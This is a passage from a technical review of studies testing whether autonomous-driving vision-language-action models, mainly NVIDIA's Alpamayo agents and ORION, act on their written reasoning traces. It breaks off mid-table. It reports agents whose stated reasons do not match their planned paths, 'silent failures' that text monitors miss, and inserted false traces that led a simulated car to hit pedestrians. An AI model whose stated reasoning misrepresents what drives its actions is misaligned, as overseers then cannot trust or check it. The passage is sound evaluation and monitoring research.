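| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
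| The traffic light is red, so slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.17 m |

ORION braked when given text that told it to keep its speed, and went faster when given text about a pedestrian. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the pedestrian text throughout a simulated drive, the car averaged 8.2 m/s, compared with 6.5 m/s with ORION's own text. The length of the text also affected the plan. Three repetitions of "depicts" lengthened the plan by 0.23 m, and 150 repetitions shortened it by 3.7 m.

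So ORION's text influences its path, but its stated reasons do not. Unfamiliar images cannot explain this, because ORION was trained in the same simulator. The agreement between its stated reasons and its path must come from something that shapes both, most likely the images.

AutoVLA is a less extreme case. Manalu and colleagues selected 202 scenes in which its trace contained a definite decision to go left or right, and its path ended on the stated side in 187 of them. But compared with paraphrasing the text, replacing the decision with one from another scene moved the path only 0.01 m more, while deleting the text moved it 0.45 m more. The path seems to depend on having some text in that position, but much less on which decision the text states.

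AutoVLA's route instruction may cause the agreement by producing both the word "left" and the left turn. If the text and the path each follow the instruction 96% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree in 0.96² + 0.04² ≈ 92% of cases without either influencing the other. This is about the rate that Manalu and colleagues observed. A tester could check this explanation by changing the instruction and keeping the trace fixed.

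Disagreement between a trace and the car's action can be misleading too. The Alpamayo agents often brake early and approach an obstacle at a crawl. Their traces still call for slowing down when the car is already moving too slowly to decelerate much, so the measure counts a mismatch even if the earlier traces caused the braking.

### Braking for an invented pedestrian

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently from ORION when Nguyen and colleagues replaced its trace on the same empty road. The text "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the planned distance over the next two seconds by 0.35 m. A text about an invented stationary car shortened it by 0.39 m, and a text with an instruction to accelerate on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 m. All three changes were in the direction the text called for.

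Inserting the false text at every step of a drive increased the effect. After 5.9 seconds, the car had covered 14.9 m less than normal with the invented pedestrian and 20.1 m less with the invented car. Constant braking that shortens the distance covered by 0.35 m in two seconds would shorten it by only about 3 m in 5.9 seconds. In the simulated drive, each new plan started from a lower speed and the agent received the false text again, so the effects accumulated.

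This is good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the stated decision, but not that it responds to the stated cause. Both braking texts begin with an instruction to stop, and their effects were similar. The agent might have braked just as hard if given an irrelevant reason, such as "Stop because the sky is blue". Nguyen and colleagues did not shuffle Alpamayo's text either, so the single word "stop" may account for much of the effect.

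Nguyen and colleagues also put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a text saying that the road was clear. With its own traces, the car always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped for a stationary car in all four. They conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous, but not when it fills the lane. The difference between the two pedestrian positions could easily be chance. The difference between the pedestrians and the stationary car is more convincing, since seven collisions in eight runs against none in four would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

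Manalu and colleagues tested the influence of the text on real images. They edited traces for 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives, and for 799 scenes from DriveLM. The table expresses the average shift in the path, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase, as a share of the shift caused by blanking the cameras:

| Agent (dataset) | Text deleted | Dots instead of text | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated by a template |
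|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Alpamayo 1.5 is the only one of the four that responded clearly to all three changes of decision, but deleting its trace moved the path no further than rewording it did. This suggests that the agent can usually produce the same plan from the images and its recent motion, so a trace that agrees with them adds little. A false trace can still move the path away from that plan.

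### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strong, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. Chembu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on one scene, hiding different parts of its input. It planned the same path every time, even though its traces called for incompatible behaviours. OpenREAD's path also stayed the same whenever its input included the images. One scene is enough to show that a trace can have no effect, but not how often this happens.

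The other two conclusions are closer than they sound and don't contradict each other. If Alpamayo 1.5 continued the gentle braking that put it 0.35 m behind in two seconds, its path would lag by an average of about 1.2 m over the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory. Manalu and colleagues measured average shifts of 0.48 to 0.64 m beyond the effect of a paraphrase, so the influence in simulation was perhaps twice as large.

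Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies measure the change. Nguyen and colleagues divide the average change by its spread, which gives a large value if a small change occurs consistently. They also let the change accumulate over a drive. Manalu and colleagues divide by the effect of blanking the cameras, which is large for Alpamayo 1.5 (3.28 m).

The roads also differed, and a busy road gives the agent many more reasons for its speed and position than an empty one. In addition, Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on real images but tested on simulated ones. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this mismatch weakened its vision and made it depend more on the text, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

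Nguyen and colleagues measured only how far the car planned to travel, so their results don't cover steering. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5's unedited trace stated a side, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, about what chance would produce. The median endpoints of paths with "left" in the trace and paths with "right" were only 0.01 m apart.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the endpoint is a poor measure of a small sideways movement. Alpamayo often writes that it will nudge to one side to pass an obstacle. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s nudges 0.5 m to the right on a road that bends left with a radius of 500 m. In 6.4 seconds it travels 64 m and the bend takes it about 4 m to the left, so the test would count a correctly executed nudge as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended 7 m apart, which suggests that many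 were turns, and the endpoint identifies turns much more reliably. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane would be a fairer test.

Some mismatches are real, however. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After Manalu and colleagues removed the truck from the images, the agent wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path barely changed. Comparing two paths on the same road avoids the problem with bends.

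The tests indicate that Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision affects its speed, especially when little in the images contradicts it. The evidence that the trace guides its steering is much weaker, and no test has examined whether the stated cause matters.

### When Alpamayo-R1 writes "stop"

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) compared unedited traces from the earlier Alpamayo-R1 with the planned paths, running the model three times on each of 100 real clips. The path matched the trace in 62.1% of cases when the stated action was stopping, 69.0% when it was slowing down, and 100% when it was keeping the lane or nudging.

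The average over all runs was 48.3%, which is lower than all four of these figures, so it must include other actions or traces that scored worse. The perfect result for nudging also differs sharply from that of Manalu and colleagues, who found that Alpamayo-R1 ended on the stated side in only 59 of 121 cases. Both studies used NVIDIA's recordings, so the difference probably comes from how they define a match. Mayumu and colleagues give their rule for turns but not for nudges.

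The rule for stopping is strict, because it requires a speed below 0.5 m/s at the end of the path. Suppose a car at 15 m/s begins to brake at 2 m/s² for a distant red light. After 6.4 seconds it is still moving at 2.2 m/s, so it fails the rule even though it is doing what the trace says. But in 50 of the 78 mismatches, the agent wrote that it would slow down or stop and then continued, and the rule seems unlikely to explain them all.

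Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area. Both the trace and the path changed in 83.4% of 265 runs, and they classify these runs as faithful. In 14.3%, the path changed but the trace did not. They call these silent failures because someone who monitors only the text would miss them.

The test does not justify either label. If the blur changes both the trace and the path, it may have caused each change separately. If only the path changes, the same short trace may still describe the new path correctly, since "slow down for the car ahead" fits many paths. How serious a silent failure is depends on how far the path moved, and the paper does not state the threshold.

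A similar problem affects their mathematical definition of faithfulness, which requires that the trace give no further information about the path once the scene is known. An agent that ignores its trace completely would satisfy this requirement. If the trace does guide the path, and the same scene can lead to different traces, then knowing whether the agent wrote "stop" or "keep speed" should help to predict what it does, even when the scene is known. This matters for Alpamayo-R1, whose traces for the same scene varied with the random numbers in 88 of the 100 clips.

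The study also reports figures on grounding and completeness. The trace left out a nearby pedestrian in 94 of 282 runs, but this count includes people up to 30 m behind the car or 15 m to the side, and a Chain of Causation trace is supposed to omit anyone who does not affect the decision.

### Rewarding or forcing agreement

One proposed remedy is to reward agreement between the trace and the path, as NVIDIA does. Comparing two of its models gives some idea of whether this increases the trace's influence on the path. The public version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Negating the stated decision had 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras in Alpamayo-R1 and 18% in Alpamayo 1.5. In the simulated tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the invented obstacles shortened Alpamayo 1.5's plan six to eight times as much as Alpamayo-R1's,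 though the text of their paper gives a factor of three to five.

This suggests that the reward made the path follow the text more closely. But the reward may not be the only cause, because Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and learned from more data, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The later agent also did not follow its stated side more often, even though NVIDIA's reward covers steering as well as speed.

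Reinforcement learning without such a reward seems to achieve little. Song and colleagues rewarded their agent for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right output format, so it could earn every reward without connecting its reasoning to its path. This is the agent that reversed its manoeuvre after they mirrored its past positions, while the reasoning in its trace still supported the original direction.

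*Commit2Drive* (2026) instead builds the connection into the network. The agent states its decision in words, and a "Maneuver Bank" translates it into a description of the required motion. This description goes directly to the part of the network that plans the speed. The translation uses only the stated decision and nothing from the language model's internal state. Training also penalises speeds that do not fit the decision.

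Alpamayo's path decoder can bypass the trace more easily because each of its layers also has access to the images and the car's past motion, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes. The design of *Commit2Drive* should make the stated decision harder to ignore, but it gives the stated cause no role. "I slow because the pedestrian is crossing" and "I slow because of the billboard" contain the same decision, so the bank would translate them into the same motion.

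### Taking the reasons from a planner's rules

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to connect the cause to the path by taking the training reasons from rule-based planners. These planners calculate a path from explicit quantities, such as the distance to a red light and the distance the car needs to stop. A program records these quantities as the planner runs.

The method uses three planners in simulations based on nuPlan. The first follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, the second adds rules for changing lanes, and the third generates several candidate paths, checks them for safety and chooses the one with the best score. Gao and colleagues use the planner that performs best in each type of situation and discard drives that end in a collision or leave the road. A program then turns the planner's internal values into text with four parts: the scene, the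 active constraint, the options considered and the decision. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters learns to write this text from camera images and then output the planner's path.

In one example, the car is travelling at 4.3 m/s towards a red light 11.6 m away. The rule requires a gap of 12.9 m, so the planner begins to brake gently. The text gives the remaining distance and the new acceleration for every half second until the car stops. A longer version explains each step in full sentences.

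The model learned from 77,558 examples in 520 simulated scenarios, of which Gao and colleagues set aside 30% for validation and testing. The table compares the results with those of a model that learned the same paths without reasons. The miss rate is the share of paths whose error exceeds a fixed limit:

| Cameras | Reasons in training | ADE over 3 s | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.47 m | 8.3% |
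| 3 | Short | 0.28 m | 6.9% |
| 3 | Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.4% |
| 8 | None | 0.54 m | 10.1% |
| 8 | Short | 0.27 m | 6.5% |
| 8 | Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.0% |

These improvements are large, and the short reasons account for most of them. But the tests were open-loop, and the right answer was the rule-based planner's path, so it is not surprising that the planner's own calculations helped. They might help less in predicting the path of a human driver, who does not follow the planner's rules.

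Gao and colleagues argue that the method couples the reasoning to the motion "by construction". This is true of the planner, whose program uses the recorded values to compute the path. The trained model, however, learns that certain texts and certain paths go together. It could still produce both the text and the path from the images and the car's recent motion, as ORION seems to do, without using the text to choose the path.

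A better reason to expect some influence here is that the text almost contains the path. In the red-light example, the remaining distance falls from 11.6 m to 9.4, 7.3 and 5.4 m. Subtracting the last three from 11.6 m gives the car's positions as 2.2, 4.3 and 6.2 m, and the path that follows lists 2.17, 4.27 and 6.18 m. A model that has already written the distances can get the positions by subtraction, which is probably easier than working them out again from the images.

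This could also explain the smaller errors, since the model works out the path step by step before outputting it. Even if the path depends on the distances, the words "red light" may have no effect. Testers could replace "red light" with "stopped car" and keep the numbers, then restore the words and change the distances. Gao and colleagues did not edit the trained model's text in this way, so it is still unknown whether the model inherited the planner's faithfulness.

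The method also slows planning. Its detailed answers are about nine times as long as answers without reasons, and its short answers are about three to four times as long.

### When the stated reason is wrong

Making the path depend more on the trace helps only if the trace is reliable. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a strong connection lets errors in the text affect the driving, but a weak one means the text does not explain the driving. On a quiet suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while its traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a statement that the road was clear, it finished the route every time. ORION also described many things that were not there, but these errors probably do less harm because its driving depends so little on what its text means.

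The danger is greatest when a false trace removes a reason to brake. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for no reason. The car should then continue only if the probability of a pedestrian in its path is below 0.1%. In the simulated scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's traces left out a pedestrian in its lane about a quarter of the time until the car was within 10 m. If the images suggest a 20% chance of a pedestrian and the trace mentions nobody, the probability falls only to

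0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 6%,

even if the trace never invents a pedestrian and its mistakes are independent of the images. That is still about 60 times too high to continue. In practice, the trace comes from the same images, so its silence should count for even less.

A trace that warns of a pedestrian does not need to be nearly as reliable to justify slowing down. An agent could therefore use its reasoning only to become more cautious, for example by planning once with the trace and once without it, then taking the slower plan. This would have protected the pedestrians whom Alpamayo 1.5 hit after reading that the road was clear, if it would have braked for them without any trace. It would not have helped on the suburban road, where the traces described obstacles that did not exist.

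## Does reasoning make the driving safer?

Writing a reasoning trace could make an agent drive more safely even if the trace doesn't explain its decisions, and following a trace closely could make it drive worse. Testing whether reasoning helps requires comparing agents with and without reasoning while they control a car. CF-VLA's gains come only from open-loop tests, in which the agent doesn't control the car. Two closed-loop comparisons found no benefit. SimLingo scored about the same with and without commentary, as did the agents that Song and colleagues trained with and without reasoning. Most of the other evidence concerns NVIDIA's Alpamayo models.

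### Alpamayo-R1 with and without reasoning

For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's researchers trained copies of one base model on the same data to produce a trajectory alone, meta-actions and a trajectory, or a Chain of Causation trace and a trajectory. The table shows the average error over six seconds for the best of six planned trajectories:

| Test | Trajectory only | With meta-actions | With reasoning trace |
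|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, no route | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Ordinary scenes, 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Difficult scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

The trace reduced the error by 2% to 7% in ordinary scenes and by almost 13% in difficult ones. Meta-actions alone produced about half the improvement in difficult scenes, so naming the manoeuvre may matter as much as giving a reason for it. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures. In a separate test, increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced the error by a similar amount, 11%.

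They then let the trajectory-only model and Alpamayo-R1 drive in the simulator AlpaSim. The test consisted of 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen because the car had to interact closely with other road users:

| Measure | Trajectory only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
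| The same, without rear-end encounters | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The original abstract describes these results as a 35% reduction in leaving the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters. But in 75 scenes, the difference in close encounters is about one scene. A test would need roughly 5,300 scenes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 4% to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The evidence about leaving the road is better but not strong. If the margins are standard errors, the difference of 6 points is 1.7 times its standard error.

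The last row of the table suggests no benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with the other rows. Close encounters of any kind occurred in only 4% of the trajectory-only runs, so ignoring the rear-end ones should not more than double the distance between events. The abstract of the January 2026 revision of *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 35% reduction in close encounters and no longer mentions leaving the road. NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the original percentages next to a reminder to update them for the 10-billion-parameter model, so they are not evidence about that model.

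Reinforcement learning reduced close encounters further, but most of that reduction came from the safety reward, which depends only on the path. The rewards for good reasoning and for agreement between trace and path had lowered the rate only from 6.9% to 6.2%.

NVIDIA also put Alpamayo-R1 in a test car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. This shows that the model can run fast enough to control a real car. *Alpamayo-R1* gives no distance, number of drives or results for a car without reasoning, so the road tests cannot show that the reasoning trace made driving safer. Even 100 km without an intervention would be compatible with a true average of one intervention every 33 km. The paper's conclusion that the improvements in simulation carry over to real roads therefore goes beyond what these tests measured.

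### What an AlpaSim score measures

The AlpaSim score in these tests is the distance driven divided by the number of events, where an event is leaving the road or a close encounter. NVIDIA reports scores of 0.73 ± 0.01 km for the public Alpamayo 1 on 910 scenes and 1.50 ± 0.13 km for Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 scenes, so the newer model drove about twice as far between events. Its open-loop error was also lower, at 0.911 m instead of 1.22 m, although the two models' open-loop tests used different numbers of samples. The improvement is weak evidence that the reasoning traces help, because the newer model has more than three times as many parameters and far more training data, and NVIDIA published no version of it without reasoning.

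Closed-loop scores can reveal differences that open-loop errors barely show. *Alpamayo-R1* compares generating a trajectory token by token with generating it using the separate decoder. The decoder reduced open-loop error by only 5%, from 0.681 m to 0.644 m. In closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, it increased the distance between at-fault events from 0.59 ± 0.17 km to 1.27 ± 0.34 km and the share of trajectories with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. A slightly jerky or misplaced path adds little to open-loop error, but when the agent drives, each plan starts from wherever the last one left the car, so small errors can accumulate. The choice of decoder also seems to have mattered more than the reasoning trace did.

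Dividing distance by events can reward a slow car. Suppose one agent covers 50 m per scene and has an event in 5% of scenes, while another covers 150 m and has one in 20%. The first scores 1 km per event and the second 0.75 km, although the first makes only a third of the progress. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which tests a driving model alongside Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5, recommends interpreting an AlpaSim score together with progress and safety events.

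NVIDIA's 2026 driving competition in AlpaSim uses a different rule, which *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, sets out. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 m sideways from the route. Otherwise the score is

min(p / 0.8, 1),

where p is the car's progress relative to the recorded drive. A car that makes 60% of the recorded progress without an incident scores 0.75, and one that makes 80% or more scores 1.

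The new rule also changes how a car that goes far off course is scored. Under the older protocol, which *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes for Alpamayo 1.5, incidents count only while the car is within 4 m of the recorded path, so a collision after a larger detour is not counted. The competition treats the detour itself as a failure, but its software at first wrongly failed some cars for leaving the route corridor. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports a correction on 22 October, after which the organisers re-evaluated the existing results.

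Agent rankings may not depend much on how the simulator draws its images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* ran four agents both in scenes reconstructed from recordings and in scenes from a generative world model, and the order by total incidents was the same in both. This is a limited test, because three of the four agents were Alpamayo 1.5 with one, two or four cameras.

Neither scoring rule directly penalises breaking traffic laws. *AXE* (2026) describes a competition entry with 48.3 million parameters that can drive through a red light because its planner's training labels do not include the state of traffic lights. In AlpaSim, the car loses points for this only if it leads to an incident counted in the score. A trace containing the correct instruction "stop for the red light" could therefore make a car safer without raising its score.

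### A small network without language

KE:SAI's driving network, which doesn't use language, scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. It has 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than either Alpamayo model. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the car's speed, and up to three points on the route, 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. KE:SAI trained it in less than a day on a single computer with eight high-end graphics processors. The training data was about 1,800 hours of public recordings, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.

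The result shows that an agent can drive at least as well as these two Alpamayo models in AlpaSim without reasoning in language. Any benefit the two models got from their reasoning traces was smaller than the combined effect of the other differences between the systems.

This comparison cannot show that reasoning is useless or harmful, because several of these differences could explain the result. KE:SAI designed its training to prevent the network from simply copying the car's past speed. Its training data include about seven hours from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped the network cope with the simulator. A point 40 m ahead also specifies the route more precisely than an instruction in words. On the other hand, Alpamayo had far more parameters and data, and KE:SAI used no reinforcement learning. Isolating the role of language would require training an Alpamayo model by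 KE:SAI's method, with and without traces.

Practice in the simulator may be one of the most important differences between agents. NVIDIA reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the driving of Alpamayo 2 Edge by 48.9% over the best version without it. No experiment has found nearly as large a gain from adding a reasoning trace, though the measures differ.

AlpaSim may also be a poor test of the benefits of language, because its scenes come from ordinary recorded drives and those benefits should be greatest in situations that such recordings rarely contain. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* selected 100 difficult scenes, but its criterion emphasises speed and turning and leaves out collision risk. A small network can learn to take a sharp bend from 1,800 hours of driving, but it is less likely to learn what to do about a ladder falling off a van.

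### Better paths without better reasons

If an agent's reasoning guides its driving, training that improves one should usually improve the other. Foutter and colleagues tested this with two Alpamayo models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. For 200 recorded scenes, an annotator judged whether the two models' reasoning traces differed substantially and whether each matched the image. The researchers then recorded which model planned a path closer to the human driver's, separately for steering and speed.

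Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Steering improved most reliably when the new trace was better than the old one, which suggests some connection between reasoning and steering. But steering also improved when neither trace matched the scene, and when the annotator preferred the old trace. When the two traces were similar, speed improved about as much whether or not they matched the scene.

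This is evidence that an agent can learn to drive better without learning to reason better, but it does not measure how much the reasoning helps. Dividing 200 scenes into several categories leaves few in each. With 25 scenes, for example, a 60% success rate for the newer model would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance. The test was also open-loop, and a path closer to the human driver's isn't always safer.

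Foutter and colleagues also trained a critic called Pinocchio to apply their consistency checks, and used its score as a reward to train a driving agent. This agent was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading driving agent to hazards they had painted into 66 scenes, and its ordinary driving scores remained competitive. Training for coherent reasons may therefore help in unusual scenes, although the test covered only the agent's planned responses.

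### Turning the influence of the trace up and down

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, provide the most direct test of whether Alpamayo 1.5 drives more safely with its trace. Their method, CoC-CFG, makes the trace's influence adjustable without retraining the model. At each step of Alpamayo's trajectory decoder, Seo and Joa calculate the direction of change twice, once with the trace (v₁) and once after removing it from the language model's cache (v₀). They then use

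v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀).

A weight w of 0 removes the trace's influence, 1 gives the original agent, and 2 doubles the influence. For example, if the direction for one acceleration value is −1 without the trace and −3 with it, a weight of 0.5 gives −2 and a weight of 2 gives −5.

The best weight varies from scene to scene. In one of Seo and Joa's examples, the trace calls for a lane change that the road doesn't allow, and the original agent follows the trace and leaves the recorded path. In another, the trace seems correct, but following it fully makes the agent plan to travel much too far. Seo and Joa therefore trained small networks to choose a new weight at each step of the decoder. To create the training data, they changed the weight at one step, completed the trajectory from the same random numbers and measured how close it came to the recorded drive. This measures the effect of each choice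 exactly, so the networks don't have to learn from estimates.

The table shows the results for 300 scenes in AlpaSim. A run counts as passed if the car neither leaves the road nor causes a collision. The last column shows the change in a combined measure of path error in 358 open-loop scenes, compared with the original agent:

| Influence of the trace | Runs passed | At-fault collisions | Other failed runs | Path error, open-loop |
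|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 243 | 21 | 36 | −3.3% |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 | 36 | −10.3% |
| Original (w = 1) | 252 | 13 | 35 | 0 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 | 31 | −16.5% |

Removing Alpamayo 1.5's trace raised the number of collisions from 13 to 21, although it made the open-loop paths slightly more accurate. This is the best available evidence that the trace helps the agent avoid collisions, and it shows why open-loop accuracy is not enough to judge safety. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting the trace moved the agent's path no further on average than rewording it did, but a few scenes in which the trace prevents a crash could have little effect on that average.

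The evidence is still modest. With one run per scene, a difference as large as 13 versus 21 collisions would arise by chance about one time in six. The improvement from 13 collisions to 7 with adaptive weights is similarly uncertain. Nearly all the difference between the original agent and the one without a trace is in collisions, whereas in the earlier comparison of Alpamayo-R1 with a trajectory-only model, the difference was mainly in how often the vehicle left the road. The benefit would be more convincing if both tests had shown it for the same type of failure.

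Alpamayo 1.5 learned to plan with a trace in its cache, so removing the trace may make it drive worse even if a model trained without traces would drive just as well. The agent also made a new plan only every 2.5 seconds in these runs. At 15 m/s, the car would travel 37.5 m between plans, which could make a bad plan more dangerous than it would be for an agent that plans ten times a second.

Giving an agent's reasoning trace more influence can make its plans worse, which matters for methods that try to make agents follow their stated reasons more closely. On a Waymo test that compares planned paths with paths people have rated, the original agent scored 8.24 in 358 difficult scenes. It scored 7.97 with the trace's influence doubled and 8.30 with adaptive weights. The version with adaptive weights also set a record of 8.135 on the official hidden test, ahead of DriveMA's 8.079.

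### How far the car travels while the model writes

Writing a reasoning trace delays the car's response, so reasoning makes driving safer only if it prevents enough mistakes to make up for the delay. The trace adds 70 milliseconds to each of Alpamayo-R1's plans, and a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers about 1 m in that time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and an agent that writes no trace, braking at 8 m/s², stops just in front of her. An agent that wrote a trace first would still be moving at about 4 m/s when it reached her.

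This delay is for a powerful graphics processor, and the hardware in a car is slower. According to NVIDIA, the 2-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a trajectory on the company's DRIVE AGX Thor car computer. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 2.4 to 2.9 m in that time. Writing traces only when necessary saves computing time on routine stretches. But the car may have the least time in the situations that require reasoning, so the delay in those situations matters more than the average delay.

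Larger models are not practical for a car. Even Alpamayo 1 needs a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory. NVIDIA intends its large Alpamayo models to run in data centres and train smaller ones. A small model might then benefit from reasoning during training without generating any reasoning text while driving.

Developers can also speed up the reasoning. *FlashDrive* (2026) presents techniques that reduced the time per step in AlpaSim from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds, including the time to draw the simulated images. In 100 scenes, the collision rate fell from 19% to 15% and the rate of leaving the road from 41% to 32%. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests that the faster version drives less safely.

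If a simulator waits for the agent to finish reasoning, the results can miss the effect of that delay on driving. AlpaSim lets testers add an artificial delay, according to NVIDIA's guide to the simulator. A fair comparison should use this feature to give each agent the delay it would have in a car.

### Isolating the effect of causal content

Even if an agent drives better with a reasoning trace, the causal content of the trace may not be the reason. The extra computation could help by itself, and so could listing objects or naming a manoeuvre without any statement of cause. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the same model on the same drives with different kinds of text, all equally long:

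| Version | Example of what the agent learns to write |
|---|---|
| Causal | "Slow down because the pedestrian is crossing" |
| Descriptive | "There is a van, a pedestrian and a tree. Slow down" |
| Wrong cause | "Slow down because the van is parked" |
| No content | A row of dots |

If the causal version drove more safely than the descriptive one, the improvement would probably come from identifying the cause. If these two were equally safe but safer than the version with dots, the benefit would come from naming objects and manoeuvres. If all four drove equally well, the words would not matter, though the extra computation still might. A fifth version with no text could use the same computing time for something else, such as making more plans. The trajectory-only model can make three plans in the 99 milliseconds Alpamayo-R1 needs for one plan with a trace.

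NVIDIA's comparison of trajectories, meta-actions and traces comes closest to this design, but it has no descriptive version, does not equalise computing time and would need many more scenes. Seo and Joa measured collision rates of 7.0% and 4.3%. Detecting a difference that large would require about 1,200 scenes per version if each version drove in different scenes, and AlpaSim's public release has 913. Running every version in the same scenes would reduce the number needed. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary between training runs.

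The scenes should include hazards that are rare in the training drives, along with harmless situations that look similar, so that an agent cannot do well just by braking more often.

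## Can stated reasons help people check and explain driving decisions?

A reasoning trace may be useful even if writing it does not improve the driving. Software can compare the trace with the planned path and stop a bad plan before the car carries it out. Passengers can read it to find out what the car is doing. After an accident, engineers, regulators and courts may want to use it as an explanation, which requires the trace to reflect how the agent actually decided. Software that uses the trace to warn of a bad plan does not need this, as long as its warnings come in time and are right often enough.

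### Comparing the reason with the path

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined whether a program could check Alpamayo 1.5's plans against the agent's own reasoning traces. They ran the agent in AlpaSim and collected 150 traces, each paired with its 6.4-second trajectory. They chose the pairs to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre, so the error rates do not apply to everyday driving.

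A trace is a useful standard only if it is correct, so annotators first judged the traces without looking at the trajectories. They called a trace reliable if the images supported its description of the scene, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reason made sense. Of the 150 traces, 100 passed. Among the 50 that failed, 43 contained claims about the scene that the images did not support, seven included an unsafe manoeuvre and six were illogical (some had two faults). In one case, the agent wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane.

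The traces were mostly reliable for routine driving, such as keeping in lane (61 of 75) or following another vehicle (40 of 52). They were much less reliable for lane changes (16 of 42) and yielding (3 of 8), where a check would be most valuable because the agent must judge gaps and other people's intentions.

Yu and colleagues then checked whether the car's planned trajectory matched what each of the 100 reliable traces described. It did not in 26 cases, and seven of those trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. If contradictions were unrelated to safety, a difference this large would occur about once in 1,000 tries. However, the same annotator labelled most of the pairs for both consistency and safety, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

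### A checker that knows where the lane is

An agent that plans ten times a second needs an automatic checker to compare each trace with the planned trajectory. This is hard because the trace refers to lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is only a list of positions. Yu and colleagues first tried a program with a dictionary of 200 phrases and fixed rules for recognising manoeuvres. They then gave the trace and the planned positions to a language model, which graded their agreement from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 or 2 raised an alarm.

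The language model often mistook bends in the road for manoeuvres. In one scene, the trace was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. But the car did move left within its lane, as the trace described, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

The lane-aware checker also gives the language model these distances. A program takes the possible routes from a detailed map, picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the planned positions, and measures how far each position is from the centre of that route's lane. This avoids the problem with the endpoints that Manalu and colleagues used to compare left and right, but it could hide some errors. If an agent takes the wrong exit, the program picks the route through that exit, and the car appears to be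 keeping to its lane.

The table shows the results for the 100 reliable traces. Jev 1.14 is a model that returns a probability for each possible grade without writing any text:

| Checker | Language model | Contradictions found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
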